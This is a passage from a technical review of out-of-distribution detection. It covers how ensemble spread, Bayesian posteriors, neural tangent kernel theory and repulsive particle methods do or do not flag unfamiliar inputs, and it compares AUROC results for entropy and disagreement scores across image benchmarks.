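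To see where $V$ is large, let $u_j$ be the perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, and let $\lambda_j$ be the sum of the squared training features along $u_j$. Then

$$V(x)=\sum_j\frac{(u_j^\top\phi(x))^2}{1/v_0+\lambda_j/\sigma^2}.$$

Training data along a direction raise $\lambda_j$ and shrink that direction's term. If the data do not cover a direction at all, $\lambda_j$ is zero and the term is $v_0(u_j^\top\phi(x))^2$, which grows with the square of the distance along that direction. Suppose both variances are 1, and $\lambda$ is 100 in one direction and 0 in another. An input three units along the covered direction has a variance of 9/101, or about 0.09. An input one unit along the uncovered direction has a variance of 1, so it would be judged less familiar even though it is nearer.

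These are directions in feature space, so the choice of features determines which inputs look unfamiliar. With 50 training examples at $x=-1$ and 50 at $x=1$, and both variances again equal to 1, the inputs 0 and 3 are both OOD, since 0 lies in the gap between the data and 3 lies beyond them. The bumps in the last row are the functions $e^{-2(x-c)^2}$ with centres $c$ at −1, 0 and 1.

| Features | Variance at $x=1$ (ID) | At $x=0$ (gap) | At $x=3$ (beyond) |
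|---|---|---|---|
| $1, x$ | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| $1, x, x^2$ | 0.020 | 0.50 | 32 |
| Three bumps | 0.020 | 0.90 | below 0.00000001 |

All three models are equally certain at the training inputs. The straight-line model is most certain in the gap, because the data on either side fix the line between them. If $x^2$ is added, the data cannot separate it from the constant, because $x^2$ equals 1 at both training inputs, so plausible curves can disagree everywhere else. The bumps leave the gap uncertain, but they all vanish far from their centres, so at $x=3$ every plausible combination of them predicts almost exactly zero.

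The prior matters in the same way. If the weight on $x^2$ has a prior variance of 0.0001 instead of 1, the variance at $x=3$ falls from 32 to 0.105, close to the value for a straight line.

One can also describe the model without listing features. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, write it with a kernel, $k(x,x')$, which is the prior covariance between the predictions on two inputs. With training inputs $X$ and no label noise, the variance is

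$$V(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the part the data remove. A kernel used in this way defines a prior over functions called a Gaussian process, which allows infinitely many features.

### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent takes a step on one training example, it changes the weights and therefore the predictions on other inputs too. The neural tangent kernel measures the size of this side effect. For inputs $x$ and $x'$, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

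$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

In a very wide network the gradients barely change during training, so the kernel stays nearly constant. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at its starting weights. Write $f_0$ for the untrained network, $Y$ for the training labels and $Q(x)=\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$. After training to convergence on squared error, the prediction is

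$$f(x)=Q(x)Y+\big[f_0(x)-Q(x)f_0(X)\big].$$

At infinite width the kernel is the same for every member, so members differ only in the bracket. At a training input, $Q(x)$ picks out that input and the bracket is zero, so the members agree. If an input's kernel values with all the training data are zero, $Q(x)$ is zero and each member keeps its random initial output, so training does not reduce the spread there.

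The variance of the bracket depends on two kernels, $\Theta$ and the covariance of the initial outputs. Zanger and colleagues point out that this variance is therefore not a Bayesian posterior variance, which uses a single kernel. Adding a suitable random function to each network can align the two kernels and make the ensemble Bayesian.

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the analysis to networks of large but finite width $h$. Here the kernel also differs between members, since it depends on their random starting weights. They separated the predictive variance into five parts:

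| Part | Origin | Size as $h$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Function noise | members start with different outputs | does not vanish |
| Kernel noise | members start with different gradients, so they generalise differently from the same labels | $1/h$ |
| Interplay | different kernels carry different initial outputs over to new inputs | $1/h$ |
| Covariance | the preceding sources are correlated | $1/h$ |
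| Residual | higher-order effects | $1/h^2$ |

Kernel noise depends on the labels, unlike the variance in linear regression. If every label were zero, it would disappear.

In a two-dimensional example with 300 members, function noise grew with distance from the training data, while kernel noise depended on the angle between an input and the data, measured from the origin. A detector that relied on kernel noise alone could therefore miss an input that differs from the training data mainly in scale.

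The analysis assumes that training uses squared error and very small steps, and runs to convergence. The formal results cover networks with one hidden layer, and the argument for deeper networks is less formal. The formulas also treat the initial outputs and the kernel as uncorrelated, although in an ordinary network both come from the same weights.

Full training lets the kernel move, which adds a further error to the linear description. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this error is no larger in order of magnitude than the kernel-noise terms, provided that the kernel's movement shrinks like $1/h$. They observed this rate in their experiments, but earlier work had proved only the slower rate $1/\sqrt h$. The result implies that a more detailed description of the linear model would be pointless, because the error from full training could outweigh the added detail.

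They then removed each kind of noise in turn from real ensembles. Subtracting each network's initial function leaves only kernel noise. To leave only function noise, they started every member from the same weights and replaced the shared initial function with that of a different untrained network for each member. The table shows AUROCs for the variance of ensembles trained on the full datasets, with five members in the first three rows and eight in the last two.

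| Network and ID data | OOD data | Ordinary ensemble | Function noise only | Kernel noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | clothing | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | scenes (LSUN) | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10, squared error | house numbers | 0.863 | 0.841 | 0.880 |
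| Wide residual, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | house numbers | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.899 |

Neither source of noise is always better. Function noise alone worked best on MNIST, but on house numbers it did worse than chance with the convolutional network, meaning the members usually disagreed less on the OOD images than on the ID ones. For wide residual networks, a common large image classifier, Kobayashi and colleagues report a significant advantage for kernel noise alone. However, they counted $p<0.2$ as significant, which is lenient, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gain over the ordinary ensemble was at most 0.004 on any OOD dataset. They do not claim that the theory's assumptions hold for these networks. The experiments do show that random choices made before training can still affect detection after the training loss has fallen almost to zero.

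Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question whether this variance measures uncertainty. They studied models with more random features than training examples, and trained only the weights on those features. The average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance of the members is therefore the expected squared change in a prediction when a finite model becomes infinitely wide. On this account, the variance measures sensitivity to the model's capacity, while epistemic uncertainty is supposed to measure sensitivity to missing data.

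If the features follow a normal distribution, the ensemble variance equals the Gaussian-process variance multiplied by a factor that is the same for every input, so both rank inputs identically. Dern and colleagues found that the two variances differed substantially across the input range in an example with 6 training points and 200 ReLU features, which set negative values to zero as many neural networks do. This undermines the Bayesian justification for the score, but the score may still detect OOD inputs well, since predictions far from the data may also be sensitive to capacity.

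### Does exact Bayesian inference flag unfamiliar inputs?

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even the exact posterior need not detect OOD inputs, so weak results may not be due only to a few members representing the posterior poorly. Suppose the prior includes only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere. Training data from a limited region soon establish that $g$ is correct. The posterior then puts all its weight on $g$, so the members agree on every input, including those far outside the region.

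Detection requires a prior under which many functions agree on the training data and diverge elsewhere. A Gaussian process with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

has this property. With a length scale $\ell$ of 1 and one noise-free training example, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Every input starts with a variance of 1, and only nearby training data reduce it. D'Angelo and Henning compare the reduction to a kernel density estimate, which judges how common an input is by counting nearby examples. The kernel in effect places a bump at every possible location, so it avoids the false certainty of the three-bump model at $x=3$.

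The kernels of common neural networks lack these properties. For an infinitely wide ReLU network, the prior variance differs between inputs, and the covariance between two inputs is not a simple function of the distance between them. D'Angelo and Henning trained such models on points from two concentric rings and treated the centre and the space between the rings as OOD. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both places, but the ReLU kernel did not. They also sampled the posterior of finite ReLU networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow method, and found that these networks behaved much like the infinite ones.

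They also argue that good predictions and good detection can require different priors. On training data from a noisy sine wave, a prior that allowed only periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF prior. But the spread under the periodic prior stayed small far outside the range of the training inputs, so it no longer indicated where the data had been. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of detection. If the wave continues outside that range, the predictions remain accurate and a user has little reason to reject them, even though the inputs are OOD. If the wave stops, the spread gives no warning that the predictions are wrong.

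The same paper's image experiment is the most direct reply to the objection, because the RBF kernel, which has the better theoretical justification, did not consistently outperform the ReLU kernel. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two digits and used the standard deviation of the predictions as the score. With the other eight digits as OOD inputs, the ReLU kernel had an average AUROC of 0.884, while the RBF kernel ranged from 0.849 to 0.892 depending on its length scale. With clothing as OOD inputs, the ReLU kernel reached 0.995 and the RBF kernel 0.893 to 0.990.

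Part of the explanation is that pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two images are. Some OOD images were closer to the training images than some ID test images were, so no length scale could separate them all. D'Angelo and Henning also warn against drawing broad conclusions from a few OOD datasets. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the points where the ReLU model was most certain hardly looked like digits. A benchmark of only real photographs and drawings would never test those points.

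Another response is to accept the objection and choose a better prior. Several methods specify a prior directly over functions, and some particle methods push the members' predictions apart with function-space repulsion. In practice, these methods need a set of inputs on which to impose the desired behaviour. D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing this set to training on OOD examples, because both require anticipating where unfamiliar inputs will lie.

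The expectation that D'Angelo and Henning dispute is still common. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) states that epistemic uncertainty should be low inside the training set and high outside it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further than D'Angelo and Henning. They argue that uncertainty about an input's label is different from whether the input comes from another distribution, and that confusing the two causes errors that neither larger models nor better estimates of epistemic uncertainty can remove.

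### Sampling error in the spread

Even where the true spread would separate ID from OOD inputs, a small ensemble only estimates it. Suppose the $M$ predictions on an input are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $S^2$ be their sample variance, with divisor $M-1$. Then $(M-1)S^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $M-1$ and variance $2(M-1)$. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error:

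$$\frac{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}{M-1}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}.$$

This is about twice the relative error of the standard deviation given earlier. Zanger and colleagues prove that the chi-squared distribution holds for ensembles of infinitely wide networks trained on squared error.

The error can put inputs in the wrong order. The last column below shows how often an OOD input has the higher estimate when its true variance is twice that of an ID input, treating the two estimates as independent:

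| Members | Relative standard error of the variance | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 74% |
| 10 | 47% | 84% |
| 20 | 32% | 93% |
| 50 | 20% | 99% |

If all ID inputs had the same true variance and all OOD inputs had twice that variance, the last column would also be the expected AUROC. A five-member ensemble could score 0.74 even though an ensemble with unlimited members would detect OOD inputs perfectly.

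Summing the variance over several outputs makes the estimate less noisy. If $C$ outputs vary independently and equally across $M$ members, the relative error of the total variance is $\sqrt{2/(C(M-1))}$, or 22% for ten outputs and five members. The improvement is usually smaller in real networks, because their outputs share features and a few classes often account for most of the variance. The formula also assumes normally distributed outputs, and softmax probabilities are far from normal when members are confident.

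Adding members reduces only this sampling error. The estimate converges to the true variance of the members' predictions, which can still be small on OOD inputs because of the features, the prior or the initialisation.

### More members, but less to learn about errors

A precise estimate of spread can also be of little use for a related task, finding the inputs that an ensemble classifies wrongly. Bernardino and Aparicio studied it with a simple model of a two-class problem. Each input has a true label $y$ of −1 or 1 and belongs to an ordinary or a shifted regime. Member $m$ produces the logit

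$$a_m=y\mu+u+\varepsilon_m.$$

Here $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence for the correct class, and $u$ is an ambiguity that all members share, with variance $s^2$. Each member also has its own noise $\varepsilon_m$, with variance $\tau_0^2$ in the ordinary regime and $\tau_1^2 \ge \tau_0^2$ in the shifted one.

With more members, the sample variance of the logits becomes more precise, so it separates the regimes better. But averaging also cancels more of the members' separate noise. In regime $z$, the total noise in the mean logit has variance

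$$v_z=s^2+\frac{\tau_z^2}{M}.$$

If the mean logit has absolute value $r$ and the ensemble predicts the class that matches its sign, the probability of an error is

$$q_z(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{2\mu r/v_z}}.$$

As $M$ grows, $v_0$ and $v_1$ both approach $s^2$, so the two error probabilities become equal. Take $\mu=1$, $s=0.5$, $\tau_0=0.3$, $\tau_1=1.8$ and $r=0.5$. With three members, the error probability is 2.7% in the ordinary regime and 32% in the shifted one, so knowing the regime is very useful. With 50 members, the probabilities are 1.8% and 4.0%. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that the gap is at most $0.23(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)/(Ms^2)$. Most of the remaining errors come from the shared ambiguity, which produces no disagreement.

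They also simulated a reviewer who can check only 10% of the inputs, using 40 combinations of ensemble size (3 to 50 members) and noise ratio $\tau_1/\tau_0$ (1 to 6). In every combination, ranking inputs by mutual information found fewer of the errors than ranking by the entropy of the mean, by 13 to 65 percentage points. At a ratio of 6, the gap was 13 points with three members and 57 with fifty. As the small-scatter formula implies, mutual information depends on both closeness to the decision boundary and logit variance, so high variance can raise the rank of inputs that the ensemble classifies confidently and correctly.

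A score that combined scatter with confidence, using the formulas above, beat entropy by at most 3.7 points. At a ratio of 6, its gain fell from 3.4 points with three members to 0.8 with fifty, in line with the theory. The match is only suggestive, because the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities instead of logits, and the two rules can choose different classes. For example, logits of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative mean but an average probability of 0.64 for the positive class. The study also included no trained networks, which may share systematic errors that the model leaves out.

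These results concern classification errors. Finding errors differs from finding OOD inputs because an ensemble can classify an input from the shifted regime correctly and an ordinary input wrongly. In the same model, if the shifted regime counts as OOD and the ordinary regime as ID, logit variance detects OOD inputs better when the ensemble has more members. When $\tau_1$ is twice $\tau_0$, the AUROC of logit variance is 0.80 with three members and 0.90 with five. At both ensemble sizes, however, mutual information found fewer errors than entropy did.

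## Experiments with particles and members trained to differ

If an ensemble's members are nearly the same function, their spread is small everywhere and cannot separate ID from OOD inputs. Several methods therefore add a training term that pushes the members apart. On small problems, this brings the spread close to what accurate posterior sampling gives. On images, the gains are less consistent, and some appear in scores that do not measure spread.

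### Why separately trained members can end up alike

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that training a deep ensemble does not reward its members for differing, so their diversity depends on chance and on how many solutions training can reach.

Linear regression is the extreme case because, with enough data to determine every weight, the squared error has a single minimum and every member converges to it from any starting point. Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Particle Variational Inference via Estimation of Functional Gradients*, tested this with three weights, where a formula gives the exact posterior. The error in the members' covariance was 1.0 in every run for a deep ensemble, and 0.125 for a particle method with repulsion.

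A neural network's loss has many minima, so ensemble members rarely coincide completely. D'Angelo and Fortuin expect members to become more alike as networks grow. Training gets stuck at a point only if the loss curves upward in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of directions increases, so large networks depend less on where they start. They cite work in which an ensemble's test error approached that of a single network as the networks grew. But members with equal test errors can still differ on OOD inputs. In the infinite-width theory of the previous section, each member retains part of its random initial function in regions far from the data.

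Steger and colleagues describe another cause. If a few input features predict the label very well, every member may learn to rely on those features, no matter how different their starting weights are. The members can then reach distinct minima and still make similar predictions on an unfamiliar input.

### Attraction and repulsion

Let $w_i$ be the weights of particle $i$. Ordinary training moves each particle uphill on the log posterior. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Liu and Wang introduced in 2016, instead moves particle $i$ a small step in the direction

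$$\phi(w_i)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j\Big[\underbrace{k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}\log p(w_j\mid D)}_{\text{attraction}}+\underbrace{\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)}_{\text{repulsion}}\Big].$$

The kernel $k$ measures how close two particles are. It is usually the RBF kernel from the previous section, applied to weights instead of inputs, with a bandwidth $h$ in place of $2\ell^2$.

The attraction term averages the uphill directions of all the particles and gives the most weight to those near particle $i$. A particle can therefore follow its neighbours towards a good fit. For the RBF kernel, the repulsion term is

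$$\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)=\frac{2}{h}(w_i-w_j)\,k(w_i,w_j),$$

which points from particle $j$ towards particle $i$ and so pushes $i$ away. The push is weak between distant particles, because $k$ falls quickly with distance.

With one particle, the repulsion is zero and the formula reduces to ordinary training. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021) shows that a deep ensemble is also a special case of the formula. Its kernel equals $M$ when a particle is compared with itself and zero otherwise, so the particles neither share gradients nor repel each other.

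D'Angelo and Fortuin object to the averaged gradients, because two particles that are close in weight space may still need to move in different directions. They let each particle follow its own gradient and derive the repulsion differently. Suppose $\rho$ is the density of the particles. Its KL divergence from the posterior falls fastest when a particle at $w$ moves with velocity

$$\nabla\log p(w\mid D)-\nabla\log\rho(w).$$

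"Fastest" refers to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The first term moves the particle toward higher posterior density, and the second moves it away from regions crowded with other particles. If $\rho$ equals the posterior, the two terms cancel everywhere and the particles stop.

A finite set of particles has no smooth density, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate one by placing a kernel on each particle. The direction becomes

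$$\phi(w_i)=\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}.$$

They also tried two more elaborate estimates of $\nabla\log\rho$. The paper's title calls these ensembles Bayesian in the sense that the particles converge to the posterior, but only as their number goes to infinity.

A toy calculation with a single weight, whose posterior is a standard normal distribution, shows how far two particles are from that limit. Both members of a deep ensemble go to the peak at 0, so their spread is zero. The median heuristic, a common rule for the bandwidth, keeps adjusting $h$ so that $k$ equals $1/M$ at the median distance between particles. With this rule, the SVGD particles settle at ±0.83 and the Wasserstein particles at ±0.48, so both methods understate the true standard deviation of 1.

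The repulsion can also fail to separate the particles if the bandwidth $h$ is too large. With $h$ fixed at 2, the repulsion is always weaker than the pull towards the peak, so the two Wasserstein particles return to 0. Under the median heuristic, $h$ shrinks as the particles approach each other, which strengthens the repulsion. This may be why D'Angelo and Fortuin got better results with an adaptive bandwidth than with a tuned constant.

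### Different weights, same function

Distance between weights is a poor measure of distance between predictions. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, and 50 units have about $3\times10^{64}$ orderings. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the output either. Repulsion in weight space can therefore push particles far apart while their predictions remain identical.

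Function-space repulsion compares predictions instead. Let $f_i$ be the outputs of particle $i$ on a batch of inputs, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to its weights. The Wasserstein version is

$$\phi(w_i)=J_i^\top\left[\nabla_{f_i}\log p(f_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{f_i}k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i,f_j)}\right].$$

The bracket gives the desired change in the outputs, and $J_i^\top$ turns it into a change in the weights. Two particles that differ only in the order of their hidden units have $k=1$, so the method counts them as duplicates.

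The formula needs a prior over functions. D'Angelo and Fortuin used the one that the prior over weights implies, which has no closed form, so they needed a further approximation. The formula also needs a batch of inputs, which they took from the training data. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, argue against encouraging members to disagree on training inputs. The labels of those inputs are known, so the members cannot make different predictions without fitting the data less well.

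### Small problems and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

On small problems, researchers can compare particles with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the slow but accurate sampler from the previous section. D'Angelo and Fortuin generated 90 noisy points from the curve $x\sin x$, half with $x$ between 1.5 and 2.5 and half between 4.5 and 6. They fitted 50 particles, each a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. HMC gave wide uncertainty in the gap between the two groups. The deep ensemble and both weight-space methods were too certain there, while function-space SVGD and the function-space Wasserstein method came close to HMC. D'Angelo and Fortuin compared the methods using plots of the predictive standard deviation and gave no numerical measure of the match.

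Their classification problem had 200 points in five clusters around a ring, and they used 100 particles. The weight-space methods were uncertain only near the centre and the boundaries between classes. The function-space Wasserstein methods, like HMC, were confident near the data and uncertain away from it. The plots show the entropy of the mean prediction, so they do not show how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin found function-space SVGD overconfident away from the data, while D'Angelo and colleagues list it among the methods that came close to HMC, so the result for that method seems to depend on details of the experiment.

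Ratzlaff and colleagues plotted spread as the standard deviation of the predictions of 100 sampled functions. Their problem had four clusters and 100 training points, and each network had two hidden layers of only 10 units. Their method trains a generator, a network that outputs the weights of other networks, so it can produce new particles after training. Both this generator and ordinary SVGD gave a higher standard deviation than HMC far from the data. A deep ensemble and a variational posterior gave much lower standard deviations.

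Ratzlaff and colleagues consider this result better than HMC's because they judge the plots by whether uncertainty is high wherever there are no data. They acknowledge that the true posterior may not have this property, and the argument about priors in the previous section gives a reason to doubt that it does. If HMC is accurate here, the particles are useful for detection partly because they misrepresent the posterior. The experiment also shows that weight-space repulsion can produce spread in the predictions, at least in very small networks.

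### Entropy and disagreement on images

D'Angelo and Fortuin then tested the same members with two scores. One was the entropy of the mean. The other, which they call model disagreement, starts from the average squared deviation of the members' probabilities from the mean:

$$\mathcal{MD}^2(y;x)=\int\big[p(y\mid x,w)-p(y\mid x,D)\big]^2\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

For $M$ particles and class $c$, this is the variance $s_c^2$. The score is the expectation of these variances over the classes, but the definition does not specify the weights. With equal weights, the score ranks inputs exactly as total variance does. Weighting by the mean probabilities gives $\sum_c\mu_c s_c^2$, which can rank them differently. For example, members (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) have a total variance of 0.080, compared with 0.065 for members (0.68, 0.32, 0) and (0.32, 0.68, 0). Weighting by the mean probabilities reverses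 the order, with scores of 0.016 for the first pair and 0.032 for the second.

The first test used clothing images (FashionMNIST) as ID data, handwritten digits (MNIST) as OOD data and 50 small fully connected networks. The second used CIFAR-10 as ID data, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as OOD data and 20 residual networks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five runs, with the kernel-based estimate for the Wasserstein methods:

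| Members | Clothing / digits, entropy | Clothing / digits, disagreement | CIFAR-10 / house numbers, entropy | CIFAR-10 / house numbers, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Deep ensemble, varied regularisation | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| SVGD, weight space | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.825 | 0.710 |
| SVGD, function space | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.783 | 0.712 |
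| Wasserstein, weight space | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Wasserstein, function space | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Disagreement scored better than entropy for every method on clothing but worse for every method on CIFAR-10, including four variants that the table omits. For the deep ensemble, switching from entropy to disagreement raised the AUROC by 0.017 on clothing and lowered it by 0.107 on CIFAR-10. The differences between runs were far smaller, but each ID dataset was paired with only one OOD dataset, so the experiment cannot show which property of the data reversed the result.

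The deep ensemble's average disagreement was 6.4 times as high on digits as on clothing, but only 1.7 times as high on house numbers as on CIFAR-10 images. The members trained on CIFAR-10 evidently disagreed a good deal about familiar photographs too.

With function-space repulsion on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for disagreement rose from 0.736 to 0.758, as intended, but the AUROC for entropy fell from 0.843 to 0.791 and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.9%. The gap between the two AUROCs narrowed mainly because entropy got worse, and the entropy of a plain deep ensemble was still the best detector in this test. Repulsion may not explain all of these changes, because the kernel-based function-space method also used half the deep ensemble's learning rate.

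Members can also disagree more usefully without repulsion if they are trained with different regularisation strengths. An ensemble of this kind had the highest disagreement AUROC on clothing, 0.981, and beat the plain ensemble on CIFAR-10.

In a companion study, D'Angelo and colleagues varied the Stein update. To update particle $i$, the original function-space SVGD averages the desired output changes of all particles and converts the result into a weight change using only particle $i$'s derivatives. One variant uses each particle's own derivatives instead. A hybrid variant uses a weight-space kernel for the attraction and a function-space kernel for the repulsion, so it is no longer guaranteed to converge.

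In the test of clothing against digits, disagreement again beat entropy for all 13 variants. The deep ensemble scored 0.938 with entropy and 0.977 with disagreement, and the best repulsive method scored 0.986 with disagreement.

For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, D'Angelo and colleagues report AUROC only for entropy. The deep ensemble reached 0.854 and the hybrid 0.861. Adding random noise to each update raised the hybrid to 0.890, the best result in the study. Weight-space SVGD with noise reached 0.878, so most of this gain did not depend on function-space repulsion. The noise also raised the hybrid's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.07 to 0.22. These results favour more varied members, but because the score is entropy, they do not show that the members' spread is a good detector.

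A similar limit applies to the image tests by Ratzlaff and colleagues, whose main text gives AUROCs without naming the score. They trained on six classes of a dataset and treated the other four as OOD, with ten members per method:

| Method | MNIST AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.972 | 0.652 | 73.5% |
| SVGD | 0.989 | 0.683 | 80.3% |
| Particle generator | 0.988 | 0.677 | 76.2% |

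Both particle methods beat the deep ensemble, but they were also more accurate on CIFAR-10. Better classifiers may account for part of their advantage.

### Choosing where the members should differ

Trinh and colleagues avoid the conflict with the training labels by pushing members' input gradients apart instead of their predictions. For each training image, they compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels most affect that logit. The kernel compares the directions of these gradients between members. Two members can then give the same correct answer while relying on different parts of the image, and members whose gradients differ must be different functions. Computing the extra gradients roughly triples the training time, from 31 to 101 seconds per pass through the data for ten networks on CIFAR-100.

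In a two-dimensional classification problem, this was the only method tested that had high entropy everywhere outside the training data. On images, it mainly improved accuracy under corruptions such as blur and noise. A version that favours the directions in which the training images vary most reached 80.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.1% for a deep ensemble.

Trinh and colleagues also report that their method has higher epistemic uncertainty than a deep ensemble on OOD datasets, but they use this to measure diversity and give no AUROC for detection. Higher uncertainty on OOD data doesn't by itself show better detection, because in their CIFAR-100 experiment the method's epistemic uncertainty was higher at every level of corruption, including on clean images.

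Steger and colleagues keep the repulsion on predictions but apply it to other inputs. They froze a trained network, attached ten linear heads and compared several sets of images on which to push the heads apart. The ID data were ordinary and ambiguous digits, and the OOD data were Japanese characters, clothing and characters from many alphabets. The score was mutual information:

| Inputs for the repulsion | Ordinary digits / OOD | Ambiguous digits / OOD |
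|---|---|---|
| None | 0.994 | 0.962 |
| Training images | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Training images cut into shuffled patches | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| *Five-member deep ensemble, no repulsion* | 0.990 | 0.939 |

The patch row shows whichever of three patch settings did best on ambiguous digits. Repulsion on the training images made detection slightly worse, as expected from the argument about known labels. Repulsion on letters or shuffled patches made the heads much better at separating ambiguous digits from OOD images, but there was little room for improvement on ordinary digits. Repulsion between the heads' weights had no effect.

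The letters resemble two of the three OOD datasets, so that result partly reflects a good guess about which unfamiliar inputs the network would see, whereas the patches require no such guess. These figures are good evidence that repulsion can improve a spread score, but the comparison omits the entropy of the mean for the same heads. A method that measures the density of the network's features, without comparing any members, scored even higher on ambiguous digits, at 0.9996.

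*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares entropy and spread for the same heads. It uses spiking neural networks, whose units exchange on-or-off pulses over several time steps. Heads on a frozen spiking network receive the same features, labels and objective, so their predictions tend to become highly correlated, which the paper calls diversity collapse.

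Their remedy gives the heads two kinds of images. On clear training images, each head learns the correct label. On blurred ones, which make up about 30% of each batch, the heads learn to disagree. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\text{cross-entropy on clear images}-0.3\times\text{mutual information on blurred images}.$$

Earlier methods of this kind needed a separate collection of OOD images. Anumasa and colleagues chose blur by testing five separately trained networks on altered satellite images. Average mutual information rose from 0.023 nats on clear images to 0.288 under strong blur, the largest increase among the alterations they tried. They also used variance in this preliminary test, but did not use it as a detection score.

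For detection, they trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land use, and took two collections of aerial images, UCM and AID, as OOD data. They combined three separately trained networks with five heads each. The AUROCs for the two scores were:

| Network and OOD data | Entropy, ordinary heads | Entropy, heads trained to disagree | Mutual information, ordinary heads | Mutual information, heads trained to disagree |
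|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, UCM | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| Transformer, AID | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.944 | 0.965 |
| Residual, UCM | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.913 | 0.927 |
| Residual, AID | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.929 |

Training the heads to disagree improved all three of the study's scores (mutual information, entropy and maximum averaged probability) in every row. Mutual information gained more than entropy in three of the four rows, which is unsurprising because the loss rewards it directly. Entropy was still the better score of the two in three of the four.

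Anumasa and colleagues attribute the improvement to the disagreement term and describe it as the only difference between the two kinds of heads, but their training details include others. Each ordinary head saw its own sequence of batches, while the heads trained to disagree shared one sequence and learned labels from only about 70% of the images in each batch. The blur was also new to them.

The operating point matters more to a user than these small differences in AUROC. With the transformer and UCM, the heads trained to disagree had a much lower FPR95 for entropy than five complete networks without disagreement training (12.6% against 21.3%), but a slightly higher one for mutual information (25.8% against 22.4%). Yet after disagreement training, mutual information had the higher AUROC, 0.960 against 0.952 for entropy.

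## Image benchmarks: disagreement against average confidence

Entropy outperformed disagreement on CIFAR-10 and in most of the satellite-image tests above, but those tests used small images and few classes. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) made the same comparison on ImageNet photographs, and its result is the main evidence against using spread as a detector.

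### Five networks on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 image classifiers from different random seeds, using 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID data. The nine OOD sets ranged from other, similar ImageNet classes to random noise, and included photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), textures and medical images.

Besides entropy and mutual information, they tested energy, a score computed from the logits:

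$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

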